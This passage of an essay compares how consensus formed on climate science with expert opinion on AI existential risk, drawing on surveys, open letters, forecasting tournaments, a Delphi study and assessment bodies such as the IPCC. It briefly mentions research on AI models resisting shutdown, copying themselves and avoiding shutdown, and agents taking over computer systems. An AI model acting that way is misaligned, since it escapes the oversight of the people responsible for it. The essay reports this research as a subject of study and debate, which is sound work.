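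Together that is 55 per cent, well above the 34 per cent who preferred a slower pace in 2024. The two surveys asked different questions of different samples, so the increase may or may not be a response to the summer's incidents. Even if Cybernews drew its roughly 100 respondents at random, which seems unlikely for an online poll of this kind, chance alone could move a figure like 39 per cent by nearly 10 points either way. Some 44 per cent of the respondents were in Europe and only 21 per cent in North America, where the companies involved in the incidents are based.

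The poll also shows how loosely researchers use terms such as artificial general intelligence. Some 22 per cent of respondents said that such a system, one that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, already exists, while 52 per cent said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll found that 64 per cent thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but Playtech's readers can't tell how many of those people were imagining the same system. Asked to pick the largest risk of the next ten years, 38 per cent chose misuse by people, 28 per cent chose structural effects such as concentration of power, and 20 per cent chose AI systems with the wrong goals.

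### Who counts as an expert

Climate surveys could sort respondents by expertise because climatologists who worked on attribution had spent years studying whether humans had caused the warming. Most AI researchers spend their time making systems work better, and few have studied how likely those systems are to escape control. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the first report on the 2023 round, cautions that its respondents, though experts in AI research, have no special skill at forecasting. They may be closer to Doran's petroleum geologists than to his climatologists, because they know a great deal about a neighbouring subject and have a financial interest in the answer.

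Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to measure how much AI experts know about the arguments for AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a large machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Only 21 per cent said that they had a good or fair knowledge of "instrumental convergence", Omohundro and Bostrom's argument about self-preservation and resources. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract says that 21 per cent "had heard of" it, which understates how many recognised the term.)

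People who knew more of this vocabulary tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

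His own data give this only weak support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers. Field also had three groups of respondents read warnings about advanced technology and a fourth group read an ordinary news article about AI misuse. If ignorance explained the scepticism, the warnings should have changed some minds, but the shifts were too small to distinguish from chance. The reading took less than five minutes, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from serious study.

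Familiarity with a term is also a doubtful measure of expertise. A researcher might not know the phrase "instrumental convergence" but still understand that a robot can't fetch coffee when it is switched off. In Field's survey, 51 per cent agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems, more than twice the share who knew the theory well.

### Did they study it because they were worried?

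AI safety researchers, who might seem the obvious experts to consult, are much more worried than other AI researchers. In Field's survey, respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated on a five-point scale, where 5 means strong agreement. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. This resembles the pattern in climate science, where specialists agreed most.

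But many AI safety researchers entered the field because they already believed the danger was serious, so their agreement could reflect who chose the job more than what the work has taught them. The gap between the groups would look the same if studying AI safety had made them worried. Field's survey also included about ten safety researchers at most, most of them from the AI safety fellowship programme that funded it.

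An event at Harvard gives some idea of how strong self-selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the talks began, the audience put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent on average, compared with 16 per cent among AI researchers who answered a slightly differently worded question in 2023. The audience members had chosen to spend an evening on the subject and had not reached their grimmer view through years of study.

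The same suspicion fell on climate scientists, but there were better ways to answer it. Meteorologists and oceanographers had built their disciplines for other reasons long before anybody worried about warming. Doubters could also check the claim themselves. Richard Muller, a physicist who distrusted the temperature records, assembled his own from the raw data, partly funded by a foundation associated with the fossil fuel billionaire Charles Koch. By 2012 he had announced that the warming was real and that humans were almost entirely to blame. One convert doesn't prove much, but anyone could check his calculation, and its result matched the other temperature records.

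Some claims about AI can be checked in a similar way. When the two DeepMind researchers doubted Palisade's shutdown experiment, they changed the instructions and ran it again. No comparable calculation exists for the claim that catastrophe is likely, so when a sceptic enters the field and stays sceptical, it is hard to tell whether they have examined the claim properly.

Researchers could at least find out how much of the gap comes from selection by asking students for their estimates before they choose a specialty, then asking the same students again every year. If those who go into safety research already had high estimates, the gap reflects who enters the field. If their estimates rise during the work and other students' don't, something about the work is changing their minds, though it might still be the influence of worried colleagues.

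Another option is to ask the people who build the most advanced systems. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers might be better informed because they can see systems that outsiders can't, but their employers also raise money on the promise of fast progress. Neither these interviews nor a larger survey of the same kind could establish which of these matters more.

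Palisade has published interviews with twelve current and former staff of three leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, notes that Palisade says the sample isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts and safety staff are overrepresented. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary.

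No single group has the relevant expertise on AI risk that publishing climatologists had in Doran's climate survey. The best available approach is probably to report each group's answers separately and match each claim to the group that knows the subject. Security researchers are the right people to ask whether an AI agent can break into a company's computer systems, and machine learning researchers can say whether training produces stable goals. It isn't clear that anybody's job makes them an expert on the probability of extinction.

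### Signed statements about the climate

Open letters reverse the order of a survey. The organisers write the answer first and then look for people who agree with it.

In 1992 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, published the *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*. About 1,700 scientists signed it, including most living Nobel laureates in the sciences. It said that humanity and the natural world were on a collision course, and it covered the ozone layer, fisheries, forests, soil and population growth as well as the climate. It described predictions of warming as still uncertain but the potential risks as very great, which was a fair summary of the science three years before the IPCC found a discernible human influence on climate. The warning is not early proof of a consensus on human-caused climate change, and it said that no such consensus was needed.

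The same year, about 4,000 people signed the Heidelberg Appeal, which warned against an "irrational ideology" opposed to scientific and industrial progress. Many of the same Nobel laureates signed both documents, though many people saw the two as opposed. Both texts were broad enough for one person to find something to like in each. Opponents of climate policy later used the appeal for their own ends.

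The Oregon Petition, which began circulating in 1998, is the best-known statement against climate policy. It urged the United States to reject the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions, and said there was no convincing scientific evidence that human emissions would cause catastrophic heating. It eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Any American with a bachelor's degree in science, engineering or medicine could sign, and about 0.3 per cent of the more than ten million eligible people did. The organisers' own breakdown of signatories listed only 39 climatologists.

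In 2001 Scientific American sampled 30 of the petition's signatories who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related field, and identified 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, but only one of those was an active climate researcher. Six said they would no longer sign it, three didn't remember it, one had died, and five never answered.

The petition denied that there was convincing evidence of catastrophe, so a scientist who thought that humans had caused all of the warming but that its effects would be mild could have signed it in good conscience. The 31,000 signatures would therefore not have contradicted a survey showing near-total agreement on the cause of the warming, even if every signatory had been a climatologist.

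### Signed statements about AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the letter calling for a six-month pause. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but the linguist Emily Bender called it "dripping with AI hype", according to TRT World's *ChatGPT creator among experts warning of 'extinction risk' by AI*. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, asked people to sign a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the chance of AI wiping out humanity as a priority, as it does pandemics and nuclear war.

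The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* presents its single sentence as a way to make severe risks easier to talk about. It did that very well, because once Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed, it was hard to claim that only cranks worried about extinction. But the sentence gave no probability, date or mechanism for extinction. A signatory who feared engineered viruses and one who feared a system escaping control could both agree with it while perhaps agreeing on little else.

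People also declined to support it for different reasons. OKdiario's *Preocupación entre los científicos*, a Spanish news article, reports that LeCun dismissed the apocalyptic accounts as exaggerated, while the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and two colleagues argued that other harms were more urgent. The first objection is about the size of the danger and the second is partly about priorities, but a list of signatures records neither.

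*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) has a much narrower group of signatories, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. It says there is a real risk that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research.

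The letter is better evidence than the Oregon Petition in one important respect, since its signatories know the technology directly. It also undercuts the idea that only outsiders are concerned. But it asks for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown now. The total counts all signatories equally, even when their comments differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a deadly race toward an intelligence explosion, while John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, writes that he signed because the statement helps to establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

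The total also doesn't show what share of the companies' staff agrees. The 1,171 signatories would be 23 per cent of 5,000 people with the chance to sign, but about 1 per cent of 100,000. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter, or worried about their careers. Career worries probably matter less than usual here because so many senior people signed, but employees may sign partly because their boss did. Signatures collected this way aren't independent judgements, whereas survey respondents usually answer alone and anonymously.

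Some statements are not meant to represent scientists. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists trade unions, religious groups and campaign organisations among its supporters. It shows that worry about AI extends well beyond technical circles, which matters for politics but is no evidence about what AI systems will do.

The statement most directly relevant to consensus came from the Future of Life Institute in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Hinton and Bengio signed, along with many people with no expertise in AI, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

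The Oregon Petition used an apparent lack of scientific agreement as a reason to keep emitting, whereas the 2025 statement treats such a lack as a reason to stop building superintelligence. To apply this as a rule, someone would have to decide which scientists count and how much agreement is broad enough. None of the surveys described here covered whether researchers think superintelligence can be built safely and controllably. The result of such a survey would depend heavily on how many of the people invited were AI safety researchers.

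## Probability estimates from experts

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from experts. It can take hours, and the experts have to defend their answers, whereas a survey usually gives respondents a few minutes to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. In the 1990s, elicitation showed that climate scientists largely agreed on how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but that experts disagreed enormously about how much damage the warming would do. The results of AI risk studies look much more like the disagreement about damage.

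### How elicitation differs from a poll

Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many of these studies, defines the method in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* as seeking carefully reasoned judgments about an uncertain quantity, often as a probability distribution. For example, an expert whose best guess is 3 °C can show how unsure they are by adding that there is a one-in-twenty chance of more than 5 °C.

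The US Climate Change Science Program describes a typical interview in *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008). The interviewer usually visits the expert's office, where the relevant papers are at hand, and they first agree on exactly what the quantity being estimated means. The interviewer then asks for the highest and lowest possible values, because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. If the expert says warming can't exceed 5 °C, the interviewer asks how it could reach 6 °C. If the expert can think of a way, the interviewer invites them to raise the limit. They fill in the middle of the range only after setting the limits.

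Experts are asked awkward questions because they are overconfident, even about things they can measure. For about 25 years early in the twentieth century, the stated margin of error on the recommended speed of light excluded today's value, according to CCSP. Warning experts about overconfidence seems to do little good, but making them explain how they could be wrong works better.

An expert elicitation aims to learn about the world, not what a whole group thinks, so its organisers look for people from every school of thought instead of the random sample a pollster would want. Because a lone dissenter may be right, CCSP often advises against averaging the answers. It recommends working out what each expert's view would imply for the decision.

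### Agreement on warming, disagreement on damage

Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists for *Subjective judgments by climate experts* (1995). All but one gave broadly similar ranges for climate sensitivity.

The 16 scientists may have agreed on climate sensitivity partly because it was familiar. They differed much more about how warming would change the temperature difference between the poles and the equator. As CCSP notes, the two quantities are closely related, but scientists had discussed climate sensitivity far more widely. By 1995 the Charney group's range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C was 16 years old, and some of the scientists may have started from it. The 16 also doubted that research would shrink the uncertainty dramatically within a few decades. They were about right, since the IPCC did not narrow its range much until 2021.

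Elicitation can also reveal disagreement that a consensus report does not show. When researchers asked 24 specialists how strongly fine particles in the air affect the planet's heat balance, 13 gave a lower limit clearly below the one in the IPCC's 2007 report, and 7 gave a higher upper limit. But climate scientists tend to agree on where their uncertainty comes from, which can help governments decide what research to fund. Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010) interviewed 14 leading climate scientists for *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, and all 14 ranked the effect of clouds as the largest source of uncertainty about future temperatures.

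The economist William Nordhaus interviewed 19 natural and social scientists about the economic damage from warming for *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994). He specified the amount of warming, for example 3 °C by 2090, so they did not need to argue about the physics. Their estimates still varied enormously, and those of the natural scientists were about 20 to 30 times higher than those of mainstream economists.

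Only a handful of the 19 were natural scientists, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to who happened to take part. The two groups seem to have disagreed about how well societies adapt, and neither had observed a world 3 °C warmer. An economist could point out that most of a rich country's income comes from work done indoors, and an ecologist could answer that people who work indoors still depend on food grown outdoors.

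By then most climate researchers accepted that emissions warm the planet, but they still disagreed about whether the result would be a nuisance or a disaster. If AI researchers one day agree on why models deceive people or break into computers, they may still disagree widely about whether this leads to catastrophe.

Economists have since become more worried. In an opinion survey 27 years after Nordhaus's study, the Institute for Policy Integrity (2021), a think tank at New York University, received responses from 738 economists who had published on climate change, about a third of those it invited. They were more alarmed than economists had been five years earlier, and they widely agreed that reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century was likely to be worth the cost. Because the survey asked different people different questions, it can't show how much the gap Nordhaus found has closed.

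### Forecasters who argued for months

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It recruited 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, mostly political and economic ones a year or so ahead. Participants made their own forecasts, then argued in teams over several months, with prizes for accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

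*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports that AI experts gave a median probability of 3 per cent to human extinction caused by AI by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38 per cent. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12 per cent among the experts and 2.1 per cent among the superforecasters. The two groups argued for months, with prizes on offer, but neither moved far toward the other.

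The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive version, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and debate in 2023. The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

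| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the two groups shrank from 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. The concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptical group's. The groups still disagreed after eight weeks of hearing each other's arguments, so ignorance of those arguments can't explain much of the disagreement.

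The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning possible events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether METR, or a similar group that tests AI, would conclude that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would close the gap by about 5 per cent on average, or one percentage point out of twenty.

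That result is discouraging for anyone hoping that evidence will soon produce agreement. By contrast, Zickfeld's 14 climate scientists could all name clouds as a source of uncertainty. The likely reason is that AI sceptics and worried participants disagree about what a dangerous ability would lead to. A sceptic can accept that a model can copy itself and still expect people to stop it long before anyone dies. If models still can't do so in 2030, a worried participant will wonder about the models of 2040.

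The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30 per cent and the concerned group 40 per cent. A good part of their disagreement is therefore about how soon a disaster could come and how severe it would be. Asking the same 22 people the same questions again would be useful now that METR has investigated AI agents that took over part of OpenAI's computer systems.

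### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent exercise, which ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed every round.

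The experts considered 24 risks, but each rated the severity of only those they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming no further precautions and once assuming "pragmatic" precautions that are worth their cost.

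The experts' average probability of catastrophe without further precautions was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The table gives a few of the averages.

| Risk | No further precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

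These figures are far higher than the tournament's, mainly because the threshold for a "catastrophe" is much lower here. An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. In the tournament, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, and Saeri and colleagues report that its participants put the chance of one by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent.

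Press coverage blurred the definition. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave a one-in-five chance that, by about 2030, AI would either become dangerously good at weapons or do enough damage that it "could kill millions". This combines two of the study's risks and omits the financial threshold, which is probably the easiest to reach.

The choice of experts probably raised the estimates too. The panelists were specialists in AI risk who rated the areas they worked on, and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more concerned than most AI experts. They also note that in earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did.

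People often use Delphi studies to reach consensus, but the experts in this one "diverge sharply" on how likely a catastrophe is, though most expected substantial harm. They mostly agreed on who was highly vulnerable to AI and who was chiefly responsible for making it safe. They disagreed more about misalignment (AI systems with goals their makers didn't intend) and dangerous capabilities than about risks like cybercrime, where they had past losses to start from. When each expert picked the three risks that worried them most, no risk got more than 27 per cent.

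### Why the percentages don't add up

It is tempting to combine the 18 risks into one alarming number. If each had exactly a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and they were all independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

or 85 per cent. But if the same event would set off all 18 together, the chance would be only 10 per cent. The experts' answers are consistent with either figure and with anything in between.

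According to GlobeNewswire (2026), the researchers said the figures should not be combined because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. A pathogen designed with the help of AI could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Competition between developers could lead to harm in either category if a company releases a system too early. The researchers did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, which is the number most readers would want.

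Combining several people's estimates of a single risk causes a different problem. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 50 per cent. The median is 5 per cent, while the mean is

(0.1 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 50) / 5 = 13.2 per cent

The most worried expert's estimate accounts for three-quarters of that mean. If it rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the mean rises to 21.2 per cent and the median stays at 5. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, found by multiplying the five numbers and taking the fifth root, which here is about 3 per cent. However, a sceptic can pull the geometric mean down with a very low estimate, just as a pessimist can pull the ordinary mean up with a very high one. If the lowest estimate falls from 0.1 to 0.001 per cent, the geometric mean drops to 1.2 per cent while the ordinary mean hardly changes.

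Which average to use depends on what one believes about the experts. The ordinary mean makes sense if each of them is equally likely to be right, because a one-in-five chance that the true risk is 50 per cent is a serious concern. The median makes more sense if extreme answers are mostly mistakes. The choice can affect policy. A government that would act on a risk of 10 per cent or more would act if it used the mean of these five estimates, but not if it used either of the other two averages. Saeri and colleagues report means and the Forecasting Research Institute mostly reports medians, which is another reason not to compare their headline figures directly.

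### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not rely on such estimates at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster needs some basis for a probability. An insurer can count how many similar drivers crashed last year, and an astronomer can use physics to calculate the risk from an asteroid. There are no past cases of human extinction caused by AI to count, and no accepted theory to calculate from. That leaves personal judgement, and they say that putting a number on it makes it look more rigorous than it is.

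They add that a good record on ordinary questions is little evidence of skill at forecasting very rare events. If one forecaster gives every unlikely disaster a 1 per cent chance and another gives it 0.1 per cent, then after twenty such questions probably none of the disasters will have happened, and both forecasters will look excellent even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten. It would take hundreds of questions to tell which forecaster is more accurate, and nobody can run that test on extinction.

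Their last argument is that a democratic government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine. An expert's hunch doesn't meet that standard, even if it is right.

Earlier in 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander had defended probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He pointed out that when good forecasters give such events a 10 per cent chance, about a tenth of them happen, so their estimates must contain some information even without past cases to count. That is a good answer to the claim that personal judgement is worthless in general, but it doesn't address the point about very rare events, for which nobody has that kind of record.

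The Forecasting Research Institute has checked some of its tournament's short-term forecasts. In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. But across all the questions scored so far, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no clear link between a person's accuracy and their estimate of existential risk. The track record is therefore little help in choosing between the experts' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

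The institute now also runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) said that recent test results suggested the panel's median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress. People who underestimate AI's future abilities may also underestimate its risk, but not necessarily, because the same abilities could help with defence.

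Another reply is that officials who refuse to use numbers will use words, which can be worse. CCSP warns that verbal summaries can hide large disagreements because the same word means different things to different people. Two advisers who both call an AI catastrophe "unlikely" may have 20 per cent and 0.1 per cent in mind, a disagreement that stating the numbers would reveal.

Governments also have to make decisions about AI in the meantime, including whether to regulate it at all. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* calls formal elicitation one of the only options when policy can't wait for conclusive evidence. Climate economists have also relied on it. Howard and Sylvan (2016) proposed using expert estimates to set uncertain parts of the models behind the US government's figure for the harm done by each tonne of carbon dioxide, and they cite Nordhaus's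 study as a forerunner.

The climate precedent only partly supports using experts' probability estimates for AI risk. In the economic models, as in the Charney group's calculation, expert judgement fills gaps in a structure that other people can inspect. Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI have no such structure. Even for climate sensitivity, single probabilities may overstate how precise experts' beliefs are. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* found that single probabilities did not fit some climate scientists' beliefs.

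Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is strongest against estimates of extinction by 2100. It is weaker against a forecast of $100 billion in losses from cyberattacks by 2030, because data on past cybercrime losses exist and anyone can check the forecast in 2030. Policymakers could reasonably use the Delphi study's cyber figures as rough guidance while giving very little weight to anyone's exact probability of extinction.

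The two sides' policy advice is more similar than it sounds. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a wide range of beliefs about the risk, such as better defences against cyberattacks. CCSP's advice to work out which decision each expert's view supports leads to similar policies. Given the five estimates above, all five experts would back a precaution worth taking at a risk of 0.1 per cent, but only one would back a precaution that is worth taking only at a risk of 30 per cent or more. The exact probability matters mainly for expensive measures between those two thresholds, such as a long pause in development.

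## Scientific assessment bodies

A scientific assessment is an organised review in which appointed experts state what is known, how confident they are, and where they disagree. Unlike participants in an expert elicitation, who can each give a separate estimate, these experts have to agree on a text. At the IPCC, governments must also agree on the summary line by line. Any government can therefore try to weaken the summary, but none can easily reject it afterwards. The bodies that now assess AI publish much faster and don't need government approval, so no government has committed itself to their findings.

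### How the IPCC began

*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) traces bodies like the IPCC back to 1955, when the UN General Assembly set up a committee on the effects of atomic radiation. The committee estimates how dangerous radiation is and leaves safety rules to others, so countries that disagree about the rules can still use its figures.

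Climate assessment started less officially. In October 1985 two UN agencies and an international council of scientific unions brought together researchers from 29 countries in Villach, Austria, who came as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. Most earlier estimates had covered only carbon dioxide. The Villach group added methane and other greenhouse gases, and found that the combined effect could equal a doubling of carbon dioxide as early as the 2030s. The group urged officials to start considering a treaty.

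The American government, whose departments disagreed about how serious the problem was, wanted governments to have more control over this kind of advice, so it pushed for an intergovernmental body. In 1988 the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC. Bert Bolin, who had been in Charney's group, became its first chairman. The IPCC first met in November 1988 and finished its first report in August 1990, less than two years later. An assessment that involves governments can therefore take much less than seven years, at least when there is much less research to read.

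### How the IPCC makes a report

Governments first approve an outline for each IPCC report. They and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected leadership chooses among the nominees, aiming for a mix of disciplines, regions and opinions. The authors are unpaid and assess published research instead of doing their own. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. The authors must answer every comment in writing, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers. The 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors and received more than 78,000 comments, or about 330 per author.

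Governments comment once more on the summary for policymakers, then their delegates meet to approve it by consensus, sentence by sentence. The authors attend and can refuse wording that their chapters don't support. Governments do not rewrite the chapters.

*Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sixth IPCC assessment cycle ran from 2015 to 2023, involved more than 700 authors and thousands of reviewers, and produced about 8,000 pages. The seventh cycle will end in 2029 or 2030. Counting from 1988, the first six cycles averaged a little under six years each.

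Most of that time goes into reading tens of thousands of papers and getting through several rounds of review. The approval meeting for the 2021 report lasted two weeks, so abolishing it would have saved little time.

In return, according to Buck and colleagues, governments rarely question the IPCC's summaries in UN climate negotiations, which also work by consensus. A delegate would look foolish attacking a sentence that their own government had approved a year or two earlier. Negotiators can therefore argue about what to do without first arguing about the physics, though the summaries don't oblige anyone to cut emissions.

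Delegates can also remove material from a summary during approval. In Berlin in 2014, they cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by national income because some governments feared the charts would count against them in treaty talks. The charts stayed in the underlying report, where far fewer people would see them.

### Is the IPCC too cautious?

Some climate scientists complain that the IPCC understates the danger. In 2007 it projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out what worried many specialists most, rapid future changes in how the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica flow, because models couldn't yet simulate them. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in Science that year that the search for consensus had made the uncertainty look smaller than it was. The IPCC's authors could agree on the parts they could model, so the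 range included only those. Oppenheimer's group wanted assessments to give more space to unlikely but extreme outcomes and to disagreements between experts.

The IPCC stated in its 2007 summary what the range excluded, but a planner who copied only the numbers would have missed this. The IPCC has since moved closer to its critics' position. In its 2021 report, it gave a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions, and said it could not rule out a rise of nearly two metres.

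In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Oppenheimer and a fourth author generalized the charge, arguing that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint and false alarms damage reputations more than excessive caution does. Sea level was again one of their examples. Satellites measured a rise of about 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate in 2001 had been under 2 millimetres a year.

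The IPCC has also overestimated warming and its effects. In 1990 it predicted about 0.3 °C of warming per decade if emissions continued unchecked, and the world has since warmed by about 0.2 °C per decade, partly because emissions of some gases grew more slowly than in that scenario. In its 2007 report, it claimed that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, which was badly wrong, and it withdrew the claim in 2010. A handful of cases can't establish how often an institution errs in one direction. I find Oppenheimer's more limited point, that agreed ranges come out too narrow, more convincing. It also fits the elicitation on fine particles, in which 13 of 24 specialists gave a lower limit clearly below the IPCC's.

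### Does seeking consensus suppress dissent?

Judith Curry, an American climate scientist, thinks the consensus process itself is the problem. She and Peter Webster argued in 2013 that once a body commits to a conclusion, its authors tend to favour evidence that supports it, and scientists who disagree suffer professionally. She would drop the search for consensus and have assessments set out the arguments on each side.

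The IPCC has some protection against the suppression of dissent. Almost anyone with relevant expertise can register as a reviewer, and authors must respond publicly to their comments. Well-known sceptics have also been authors, including Richard Lindzen and John Christy for the 2001 report. The paper counts suggest there was little dissent to suppress about the cause of the warming, since only a few papers in a thousand rejected a human cause.

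Curry's criticism matters more where the evidence is thin. Presenting two sides on whether humans cause the warming would give a tiny minority half of the space, but presenting only the agreed view on ice sheets might leave out much of what a coastal planner needs to know. AI assessments have many more questions where the evidence is thin, so insisting on consensus would leave out more useful information.

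### Three AI bodies

Three international efforts now assess AI or AI safety research. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The Singapore government convenes the researchers who produce the Singapore Consensus, and the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025.

| Body | Task | Who writes | What governments do | Pace |
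|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Assess climate research | Hundreds of scientists | Approve summaries line by line | Five to seven years |
| International AI Safety Report | Assess the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI | About 100 experts | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Yearly, with updates |
| Singapore Consensus | Set priorities for AI safety research | More than 100 contributors | Singapore convenes, and officials contribute | Yearly |
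| UN panel | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, except military ones | 40 experts | Appoint the members | Yearly, with briefs |

The three share some contributors. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Leslie Teo is on the UN panel and contributed to the Singapore Consensus. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be.

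### The International AI Safety Report

An interim edition came out in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* describes that edition's finding that experts disagreed about both AI's current capabilities and extreme risks. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, both timed for international AI summits. About thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers for the first full edition, but the writers had the final say over the text.

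The first edition of the International AI Safety Report recorded agreement that AI systems were improving quickly, that some harms, such as scams and fake sexual images, were already well established, and that nobody had a reliable way to rule out unsafe behaviour. Experts disagreed about how likely people are to lose control of AI. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the outcome would be so severe. The report did not give the number of experts who held each view.

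The first edition also showed how quickly an AI assessment can go out of date. About two weeks after the writers finished on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had done far better than earlier models on several difficult reasoning tests. Bengio had to add a note about this before the report came out at the end of January. In October and November 2025, his team published two shorter updates, one on new capabilities and one on safeguards, instead of waiting for the next edition.

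### The Singapore Consensus

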